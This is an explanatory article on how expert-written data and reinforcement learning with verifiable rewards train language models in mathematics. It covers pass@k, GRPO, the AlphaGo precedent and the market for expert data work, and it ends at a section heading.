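# Expert human data and reinforcement learning in training language models for mathematics

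## What the two stages are and how their effect is measured

Language models are programs that produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. To make a model good at mathematics, developers often add two stages after its general training. In the first, the model learns to imitate material written by experts, such as worked solutions. In the second, called reinforcement learning, it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. The usual claim is that expert material makes the model competent and reinforcement learning then makes it better than the experts.

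The claim is appealing because learning from its own successes does not inherently limit a model to human performance, as copying people seems to. In an essay on models trained this way, the research group Epoch AI wrote that reinforcement learning has "much greater potential to raise model performance to superhuman levels" than training on existing human text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, makes the stronger claim that human examples cap a model's performance and keep it from exploring better, less human ways of reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, described the belief as widespread but doubted it.

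### One problem through both stages

A school math problem can illustrate both stages. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that a bright middle school student should be able to solve. Human writers invented each problem and explained the solution in their own words. In one problem, Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day. Yesterday she got 68 gallons in the morning and 82 in the evening. This morning she got 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. She sells all but 24 gallons at $3.50 a gallon, and the task is to find how much she earns. In the written solution, this morning's milk is 68 − 18 = 50 gallons, the total is 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons, the amount sold is 200 − 24 = 176 gallons, and her earnings are 176 × $3.50 = $616.

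A base model has only been trained to predict the next token in a large body of text. That text includes a good deal of arithmetic, so the model may well solve this problem, but it may also ramble. Yue and colleagues found that base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no examples, but that they can solve hard problems if one samples enough responses.

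Supervised fine-tuning pairs the problem with the written solution and adjusts the model so that each token of the solution becomes more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. For a problem x with solution tokens y₁, …, y_T, the training minimises

−Σ log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where π is the probability that the model assigns. The sum gives the number 616 no more weight than the word "gallons". What the model picks up is a way of writing solutions, and this matters more than one might expect. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 6 billion parameters to state the final answer without any steps, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

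Reinforcement learning needs only the final answer, 616. The model makes several attempts at the problem, called rollouts. Suppose one attempt fails to subtract the unsold milk and ends at $700. Another treats "18 fewer" as 18 gallons and ends at $504. A third prices all 200 gallons at $700, subtracts $84 for the 24 gallons that Mrs. Lim kept, and ends at $616. A program compares each final number with the stored answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This score is a verifiable reward. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the model had to put its answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could find and check it. An algorithm then shifts probability towards the attempts with higher rewards, to maximise the expected reward.

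The $84 route earns full reward even though the human writer took another one. This supports the claim, because a method better than the expert's would also earn full reward if the model happened to find it. A bad method that happens to end at 616 earns full reward too. Cobbe and colleagues warned that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and checking the final number cannot catch them.

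Reinforcement learning also depends on human work, because people have to supply the problems and the answers. In another sample problem from the GSM8K paper, six people at a party have 36 sodas. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22, so 14 are left. The human-written solution mistakenly adds an extra 3, getting 25 sodas drunk and 11 left. Fine-tuning on this solution would teach the model the mistake, and a checker that used 11 as the reference answer would deny the reward to every correct attempt. Such cases should be rare, since Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of problems contain serious errors.

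Some developers skip supervised fine-tuning and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, hypothesizing that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model explores. The base model was still trained on a great deal of mathematics written by people, so "without human examples" means without worked solutions chosen for fine-tuning.

### The precedent from Go

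Much of the confidence in the recipe comes from the board game Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind. The researchers first trained a neural network to predict the next move in 30 million positions from games on an online server. On positions it had not seen, the network picked the human move 57% of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, it beat the network trained only to imitate human moves in more than 80% of games. The full system, which also searched through possible continuations, defeated the European champion 5–0. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

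A year and a half later DeepMind trained a new program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. It started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, reported that after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. That score overstates the benefit of dropping human games, because the new program also had a better network and a better learning algorithm. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and a longer-trained AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Master also kept some hand-designed inputs, so the human games may not explain the whole gap. The same team trained a network of Zero's design purely to imitate human players.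 It was stronger at first and stayed better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in strength within a day.

AlphaGo fits the whole claim. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human experts without training on expert data, which supports the part about reinforcement learning but suggests that expert data is unnecessary, perhaps even a handicap.

AlphaGo Zero's results do not carry straight over to mathematics. DeepMind gave the program the rules, the legal moves in each position, the scoring and the symmetries of the board. That is nearly everything a learner needs in Go, where the board is fixed, a typical position allows about 250 moves, and the scoring rule determines a winner at the end of every game. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* that a step in a proof may require an object or an intermediate lemma that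 nobody has supplied, so the set of possible moves is infinite. According to Epoch AI, attempts to improve language models with AlphaGo's kind of tree search had only modest success before plain reinforcement learning began to work.

Mathematics also lacks an opponent. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, so games remain winnable and losable at every level of skill. Polu and colleagues considered this automatic supply of suitable exercises the main benefit of self-play. A theorem's difficulty does not adjust to the prover's skill in this way. Mathematics has no single starting point either, whereas every position in Go follows from the empty board. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) concluded for their theorem-proving system AlphaProof that learning to reason across mathematics requires a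 vast and varied set of problem statements as separate starting points.

A learner starting from nothing at Go has something to learn from in the first game, because one of the two random players wins. A language model with random parameters, however, would emit random tokens and practically never reach $616 for Mrs. Lim, so every reward would be zero and training would have no success to reinforce. This seems a good reason to expect that mathematics needs some seed, meaning material that a model learns from before reinforcement learning starts, whatever was true of Go. This argument does not settle how large the seed must be or whether people must write it.

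### Pass@1 and pass@k

To find out what reinforcement learning adds, one has to compare the model before and after, and the result depends on how many attempts one allows. Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is then p itself. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and if the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p = 0.02, the model has a 2% chance of solving the problem in one attempt (k = 1). The probability that all 100 attempts fail is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so pass@100 is about 87%.

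In practice nobody knows p. Someone who sees c correct answers among n attempts might put c/n into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased estimate. They instead drew n samples, with n at least as large as k, and calculated

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. With 4 correct answers among 200 samples, the estimate for k = 100 is about 94%, against 87% from the shortcut. The shortcut errs on the low side on average, because (1 − p)^k curves upwards in p.

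A score for a whole test averages over its problems, and this is how the two measures come apart. Take a test of two problems and a round of training that makes the model much more reliable on A while it loses a rare success on B:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 before | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| Pass@1 after | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Pass@100 before | about 100% | 87% | 93% |
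| Pass@100 after | about 100% | 0% | 50% |

Pass@1 nearly doubles, while pass@100 nearly halves. Problem A's pass@100 was already at its maximum, so its improvement only raises pass@1. Problem B's pass@1 was already close to zero, so its decline almost entirely affects pass@100. When the reward is 0 or 1, the expected reward on a problem is p, so ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes pass@1, and nothing in that objective preserves rare successes.

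This tension is older than reinforcement learning for language models. Cobbe and colleagues saw it in supervised fine-tuning. As their model trained repeatedly on the same solutions, its score with one guess kept rising, while its score with 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell. They attributed the fall to growing overconfidence, which left too little variety among the guesses. AlphaGo showed a similar tension. Its self-play network beat the network trained to imitate people, but the imitating network worked better in the search. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a diverse set of promising moves.

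A model can produce less varied responses without solving fewer problems, at least at moderate k. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied reinforcement learning to a small base model and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, an American school competition. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, while the average number of different openings among 16 responses to a problem fell from 15.6 to 3.2. With 16 attempts per problem, the trained model still solved 40% of the problems, compared with 30% for the base model.

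Results at large k need careful interpretation. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve about 64% of the problems at k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the reasoning by hand. Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. Results also depend on temperature, the setting that controls randomness in sampling. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for a hundred, so a comparison at one fixed temperature can favour either small or large k.

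### Three readings of the division of labour

On one reading, reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has. Yue and colleagues drew this conclusion after finding that trained models outperform their base models at small k but fall behind them at large k. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, finding that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changed the distribution of final outputs but did not reshape the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. If this reading is right, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable, but pre-training and expert data determine the limit of what it can solve.

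Others hold that reinforcement learning adds new ability. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model developed habits such as checking its own work during training, without being explicitly taught them. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier work, ProRL, as arguing that prolonged training can let a model solve problems that the base model did not solve under extensive sampling. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) offers as evidence a group of 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and significant by the end. If this view is right, expert data would only need to raise p far enough above zero for the model to begin learning from practice.

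The two camps disagree partly about what "already there" means. A language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so every proof is literally "already there" in the base model. Yue and colleagues accept that random tokens would produce a correct solution at an astronomically large k, and they base their argument on values that are practical for a laboratory, such as 128 or 1,024. Pass@k measures how rare a correct solution is, but it doesn't determine how rare a solution must be to count as absent.

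The remaining possibility is that both happen, under different conditions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of the apparently conflicting findings to differences in how well the base model already suits the task. If so, the amount of expert data a model needs before reinforcement learning can take over depends on the base model and the kind of problem.

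## What experts supply and how a model learns from it

A language model needs material to learn from before it can start practicing, and people who know mathematics can supply it in several forms. The model can learn facts and vocabulary from a textbook chapter. It learns almost nothing from a bare answer, but a program can later use that answer to check the model's own attempts. The importance of expert data therefore depends partly on its form.

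### What each kind of data teaches

The most plentiful kind of expert data is mathematical text written for human readers, such as textbooks, papers, lecture notes and forum threads. A model learns notation, definitions, standard theorems and the usual order of an argument by predicting this text. Nobody checks most of it before training. Libraries of formal proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, are an exception, but they are much smaller.

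A problem with an answer is mainly useful for practice and testing, and the answer must be in a form that a program can compare with a model's answer. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high school competitions. Each answer has a unique form once a program has removed harmless differences in notation, so a model's answer has to match it exactly. The problems come from contests such as the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME, according to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), so they were originally written for students, not machines.

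Worked solutions supply a method as well as an answer. MATH and GSM8K both have a step-by-step solution for every problem, and Cobbe and colleagues told the GSM8K writers to explain as much as possible. A single solution shows only one method, though. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) gathered 14,223 solutions to 6,469 competition problems, a little over two per problem, from Art of Problem Solving, a website where participants post their own solutions. The hardest olympiads had fewer solutions per problem than mid-level contests, so they offer less variety, even though a learner might want it most on those problems.

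A worked solution is also tidied up, so it leaves out the false starts, the checks and the moment when the author noticed a better approach. Recorded reasoning, or chain of thought, includes these steps. People rarely write down their thinking at such length, so developers mostly get it from models. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) used a collection of 1.2 million examples, 71% of them mathematical, that contains long chains of thought by strong models.

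A model learns what counts as good work from rubrics and grades. A rubric lists what a solution must contain, and a grade records how well one attempt did, either as a whole or step by step. They matter most when there is no final number to compare, as with a proof. In October 2026 Mercor, a company that sells training data, advertised for senior mathematicians to catch "arguments that read well but would not survive peer review". The advertisement, jobRxiv's *Mathematics Domain Expert*, also asked them to turn their tacit judgment into explicit criteria. A program cannot apply such criteria by matching strings, so a person or another model has to judge each attempt.

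Three sets of problems show how the supply and the checking change with difficulty:

| | GSM8K | MATH | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Middle school | High school competitions | Undergraduate to research |
| Number of problems | 8,500 | 12,500 | 338 |
| Set aside for training | 7,500 | 7,500 | None |
| Who wrote the problems | Writers working for the data set, who could start from a model's questions | Contest authors | Invited mathematicians |
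| What a program checks | The final number | The final expression, after normalisation | The value that a short program returns |

More than seventy mathematicians wrote previously unpublished problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark for testing models, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The model submits a Python function that returns its answer, which can be a whole number or a symbolic expression. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. A verbal agreement prohibits the company from training on the problems.

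Experts wrote the problems, but many still contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. For the corrected version, released in June, Epoch AI revised 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Cobbe and colleagues estimated an error rate of under 2% for GSM8K. Difficulty probably explains much of the difference, since almost anyone can check a simple arithmetic problem but only a few specialists can check a research-level answer. The most advanced expert data therefore most needs a second check, and models have become useful for doing it.

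### How much of it people wrote

The phrase "expert data" covers very different amounts of human work. For GSM8K, people wrote the solutions and decided what the problems would be. Cobbe and colleagues gave them questions generated by GPT-3, an earlier language model, to use, change or ignore. For *TinyGSM* (2023), OpenAI's model GPT-3.5-turbo wrote both the problems, in the style of GSM8K, and the solutions, as Python programs. Fine-tuning on this data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 44.6% to 68.2%.

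People still contributed to that result. The problems were modeled on GSM8K, and its roughly 7,000 training questions were used to train a verifier, a separate model that judges solutions. The verifier helped the small model match its teacher, GPT-3.5-turbo, which had learned from a great deal of human writing. Experiments like this show that people need not write the fine-tuning examples, but not that a model could have reached the same level without human mathematics.

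Between these extremes is data that models write and people select. For example, strong models produced the 1.2 million chains of thought that Akter and colleagues used, and researchers curated them. In papers, "high-quality reasoning data" often means text by a stronger model that passed a filter.

Work that a company buys as human-made may be partly produced by a model. For a January 2026 Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy training tasks. One researcher worried about how to make sure contractors are "not just using LLMs".

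### The trade in expert work

Developers get expert data from specialised start-ups, older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, and teams inside the AI companies, according to Barber and Denain. Much of the trade is now in tasks for reinforcement learning, each consisting of an instruction and a grader that scores the result. Mathematics tasks are comparatively easy to produce because they usually need only a problem statement and a checkable answer, whereas tasks in other fields may need a replica of a website or a spreadsheet program for the model to work in.

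Mercor's advertisement *Mathematics PhD Students, Post-Docs & Recent Grads* offers $60 to $85 an hour for writing graduate-level problems and evaluating a model's solutions. Applicants must go through a mathematics skills interview. Another Mercor advertisement starts at $72 an hour for original problems about diagrams and geometric figures, with reference solutions. The senior mathematics role on jobRxiv requires a doctorate and a faculty post or its equivalent. The advertised pay is $180,000 to $280,000, although the work is part-time and on contract.

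*The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, tracks advertised pay across public job boards. On December 4, 2026, the median rate for mathematics and other technical sciences combined was $90 an hour in roles open to US residents. The median was $37 on the platform Invisible and $114 on AfterQuery.

Yearly income is hard to predict from an hourly rate when the work can stop at any time. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, follows a copywriter who joined Mercor after an interview with an AI. She had to install monitoring software. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later.

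The largest figures cover every field, including law, medicine and software. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and had more than five million experts in its network. Far fewer work at any one time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each.

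Mercor's annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, passed $2 billion in June 2026, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*. Its actual revenue in the first half of the year was $614 million, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. According to the same document, about 91% of that $614 million came from developers of AI models, and Mercor pays around two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

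Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a task in any field usually costs $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that the computing needed to train on a single task costs about $2,400, so a developer who saves money by buying a carelessly made problem may waste more on computing. One interviewee thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be falling, and another said that they are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

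### Learning by predicting the next token

Whatever the material, imitation minimises nearly the same loss as fine-tuning on Mrs. Lim's problem. For a text with tokens z₁, z₂, …, z_T, the loss is

L = −(1/M) Σ m_t log π(z_t | z₁, …, z_{t−1}),

where π is again the probability that the model assigns. The weight m_t is 1 for tokens that the model should learn to produce and 0 for tokens that it should only read, and M is the number of tokens with weight 1. In pre-training every token usually counts. In supervised fine-tuning the problem statement typically gets weight 0 and the solution weight 1.

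In Mrs. Lim's solution, the writer followed "68 − 18 =" with 50. If the model gives 50 a probability of 0.6 and gives 86, the result of adding by mistake, a probability of 0.3, the loss at this position is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. If the model had given 50 a probability of only 0.01, the loss would have been about 4.6, so confident errors produce the largest losses.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The model computes its probabilities from a score for each token. The score of the observed token should rise in proportion to 1 minus its probability, here 0.4. The score of every other token should fall in proportion to its own probability, here 0.3 for the number 86. These changes shrink as the probability of the observed token approaches 1. Training does this calculation at every position in many texts at once and repeats it over the whole data set.

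This procedure rewards the model for agreeing with whoever wrote the text. If a share q(v) of writers would continue with token v, the average loss is −Σ q(v) log π(v), which is lowest when π equals q. Suppose 90% of writers put the correct number, 50, and 10% put 86. A model that minimizes the loss matches those shares, so sampling from it gives the wrong number one time in ten.

A model trained by imitation can still do better than its average teacher. If it always outputs its most probable token, it will write 50 every time, making it more reliable at this step than the people it learned from. This works when most writers are right, but fails when most of them make the same mistake or almost nobody knows the right continuation.

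### Mid-training and fine-tuning

Mid-training and supervised fine-tuning use the same loss but differ in scale and purpose. Mid-training continues pre-training on selected material, often for tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Much of this material is ordinary documents, and the aim is to widen what the model knows and can do. Supervised fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of problems with solutions, sometimes a very small one. It teaches the model to respond to a problem in a certain way, for example by reasoning step by step and marking the final answer.

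An early example of the larger stage was Google's Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They continued training PaLM, a general language model, on 38.5 billion tokens, mostly from scientific papers and web pages with mathematical content. They processed the pages to keep the formulas, which ordinary text cleaning often destroys. The largest version's score on MATH rose from 8.8% to 33.6%. The gain came from selecting and preserving existing text, without anyone writing new solutions.

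Better selection of training data later allowed a much smaller model to match a larger one. For *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise mathematical web pages and ran it over Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They identified the websites it selected heavily from, had people mark further mathematical sections of those sites, retrained the classifier on the additions and searched again. After four rounds they had a corpus of 120 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on this corpus together with code and other text, scored 36.2% on MATH, slightly above the Minerva model with 540 billion. Fine-tuning on 776,000 problems with solutions then raised the score to 46.8%. People wrote the mathematics in this corpus and a program did most of the selecting, the reverse of the curated chains of thought.

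The boundary between mid-training and fine-tuning has since blurred. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens of mostly web text, and then on another 100 billion tokens of instructions with responses. The second stage was as large as mid-training but, as in fine-tuning, counted only the response tokens in the loss. GSM8K accuracy rose from 35.3% to 83.3%. This gain is not a clean measure of the second stage's effect, and may overstate it somewhat, because the earlier test put five worked examples in the prompt and the later one used a chat format with none. Although the first stage also included some mathematics, *Closing the Loop* attributes most of the improvement in reasoning to the second.

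### Whether reasoning data helps more early or late

It is not obvious whether a developer with a stock of good solutions should use them in pre-training, mixed with billions of other tokens, or save them for fine-tuning, where they would be the only training data. Akter and colleagues tested this by training 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One model was trained only on a general corpus, which already included mathematics and code. For the others, reasoning data made up 20% of the mixture.

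They compared a small collection, the 1.2 million long chains of thought, with a large and varied one of 336 billion tokens whose quality was uneven. A fourth model saw both. Afterwards they fine-tuned all four on the small collection, and they gave two of them reinforcement learning as well. The average scores in mathematics were as follows:

| Reasoning data in pre-training | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
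|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 42.8% | 46.1% |
| Small, high-quality | 52.6% | 50.5% | – |
| Large, varied | 75.6% | 60.8% | – |
| Both | 72.4% | 64.7% | 64.8% |

The scores in the first column are averages over GSM8K and a sample of MATH. The later columns add two years of AIME, which is much harder, so a drop from the first column to the second does not mean that a model got worse.

The models that had seen the large collection early stayed well ahead after all the models received the same fine-tuning. Doubling the fine-tuning for the model without early reasoning data raised its mathematics score to 48.1%, still below the weakest of the others. The researchers concluded that later fine-tuning cannot fully replace early reasoning data.

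That conclusion seems too strong for the experiment. The models with early reasoning data had seen about 200 billion tokens of it before fine-tuning, and the extra fine-tuning added fewer tokens than that, so the comparison varied the total amount of data as well as its timing. Doubling the fine-tuning also closed about two thirds of the gap to the model that had seen the small collection early. The result does show that a modest amount of extra fine-tuning doesn't make up for hundreds of billions of missing tokens.

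The comparison between the two collections has a similar problem. Training on 200 billion tokens from 1.2 million examples would require about 170,000 tokens per example, far more than one contains, so the model must have read the same examples many times. Its weaker result may be due to repetition as much as to a lack of variety.

In mathematics, reinforcement learning roughly preserved the difference that pre-training had made. On the average of the four mathematics tests, the model with both collections led the one with neither by 21.9 points after fine-tuning and 18.8 points after reinforcement learning. The final gap was large on AIME 2024, where the first model scored 45.2% and the second 12.3%. Akter and colleagues also wrote that the advantage widens at every stage, but they compared the final gap with an earlier average over several fine-tuning sets, some of which worked badly.

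At the fine-tuning stage, quality mattered much more than quantity. The three models with early reasoning data averaged 58.7% in mathematics after fine-tuning on the small, higher-quality collection, but only 32.3% after fine-tuning on the large one. Yet the large collection had been the best single addition to pre-training. One possible explanation is that pre-training covers a trillion tokens and mostly widens what a model can do, whereas fine-tuning comes last and sets how the model answers, so fine-tuning on short, shallow examples would produce short, shallow answers.

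A small-scale study compared how much better data and better model recipes (the network's design and training settings) have contributed to progress in language models. It took a published recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

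These numbers make it plausible that data is the larger influence on small models, but they are weak evidence about mathematics. The tests were ten fairly easy sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. The data gains came largely from better filtering of the same web pages, and the study did not examine material that experts write for training. One varied collection that includes scientific papers and code did worse than plain web pages, which suggests that technical knowledge did little to raise scores on these tests. Each of Akter and colleagues' pre-training runs used almost 5,000 times as much computation as the study's largest runs, and a large model may need careful filtering less because it has room to absorb poor text along with good.

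### Where imitation fails

Because the loss rewards agreement with the text, a model learns the text's mistakes and omissions too. An author may write "consider the function f" without explaining how they thought of it, and a model that copies this will produce functions without having a way to find them. One result of Akter and colleagues fits this explanation. Fine-tuning only on examples from the large collection with answers longer than 4,096 tokens gave a mathematics score of 61.0%, compared with 28.4% for the unfiltered collection. Longer answers tend to include more of the reasoning, though they may also belong to harder problems.

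Imitation also gives a model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. During training, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of an expert's solution, but when it works alone, it predicts from tokens it wrote itself. If it writes that 68 − 18 = 40, it has to continue from a line that no careful expert would have written, and it has had no training examples of how to do that.

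A model that doesn't correct its errors fails more often on longer solutions. Suppose it gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, and never repairs an error. It would finish an eight-step GSM8K problem correctly about 85% of the time, but a fifty-step argument only about 36% of the time. If it noticed and fixed half of its errors, it would get the fifty-step argument right about 60% of the time. Chains of thought that include corrections can teach a model to check its work, but the mistakes in them come from another person or model, and the learner's own mistakes may be different.

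Finally, a model that makes too many passes over a small set of examples can begin to memorise particular solutions, and its loss on new problems rises while its loss on the training problems keeps falling. Cobbe and colleagues found that repeated passes over GSM8K also left too little variety among a model's guesses. The usual remedy is to add new examples, but they have to be good. When Akter and colleagues doubled the amount of mixed-quality fine-tuning data, the mathematics score fell from 28.4% to 23.5%.

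## How reinforcement learning builds on a competent model

Reinforcement learning lets a model practice, which imitation does not. How much the model learns from this practice depends on how often it already succeeds, as the arithmetic of a single training step shows.

### One step of GRPO

Shao and colleagues introduced a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that also describes their web corpus. In each step, the model writes a group of G rollouts for one problem. A checker gives rollout i a reward R_i, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then calculates the rollout's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

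A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The update makes the tokens of a rollout with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of a rollout with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model then writes new rollouts.

The three attempts at Mrs. Lim's problem ended at $700, $504 and $616. Their mean reward is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 1.41 and the others −0.71 each. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a correct subtraction in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the mistake. Over many attempts, useful steps still tend to become more likely because they occur more often in successful attempts.

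GRPO modifies an earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of rollouts for the same question, which saves a lot of memory and computing. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts for each of about 144,000 questions and scored them with a learned reward model. Their fine-tuned model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K.

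In full, GRPO adjusts the model π to maximise

J = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min(ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_{i,t} } ].

Here y_i is rollout i, |y_i| is its length and t indexes its tokens. The ratio ρ_{i,t} is the probability the model now assigns to token t, divided by the probability it assigned to that token when it generated the rollout.

The clip function limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. If ε = 0.2 and a token in a successful rollout had a probability of 0.30, raising that probability above 0.36 brings no further gain in the objective. In a failed rollout, lowering it below 0.24 brings no further gain. Clipping matters when developers reuse a batch for several updates. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the ratio of new to old probability was always 1 and clipping had no effect.

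The term D_{i,t} penalises drift from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It equals s − log s − 1, where s is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The penalty is zero when both models give the token the same probability, 0.19 when the current model makes it twice as likely as the reference model does, and 1.40 when it makes it ten times as likely. The penalty's weight, β, was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. More recently, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave 0.001 as the standard value, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves the penalty out of its mathematics training.

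The division by |y_i| has the side effect of penalizing each token less in a long failed rollout than in a short one, because it spreads the rollout's negative advantage over all its tokens. A variant called Dr. GRPO corrects a bias towards longer responses, according to *OR Else* (2026).

Expert iteration uses rollouts in a simpler way. The model attempts many problems, a program discards the wrong attempts, and supervised fine-tuning on the correct ones produces the next model, which repeats the process. The "expert" is the filtered output, which is better than the model's average attempt, so no human is needed. Unlike in GRPO, the model learns nothing from failed attempts and keeps training on problems it always solves. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from that problem under either method.

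### Why the starting success rate matters

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. If fine-tuning on expert solutions raises the success rate to 1 in 20, that chance rises to about 56%. Fine-tuning has then made the problem useful for reinforcement learning about 35 times as often, although the model still fails it 95% of the time.

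The advantages depend on how many of the 16 rollouts succeed:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A single success is strongly reinforced. The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by 15 instead would give 3.75 and −0.25 in the second row. In the first and last rows, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In these rows, only the drift penalty, if there is one, still affects the model.

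*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives more relative weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. With the division, the absolute advantages in a group of 16 attempts sum to 7.7 for one success and 16 for an even split. Without it, the sums would be 1.9 and 8, so the rare success would count about half as much relative to the even split. The division helps a weak model learn from its few successes, but it can't help when a group has none.

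Groups with no correct rollout are common on hard problems. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard set within 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance. Part of this correlation is inevitable, because a weaker model fails more problems whatever the cause of its weakness.

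### Patel's argument for expert demonstrations

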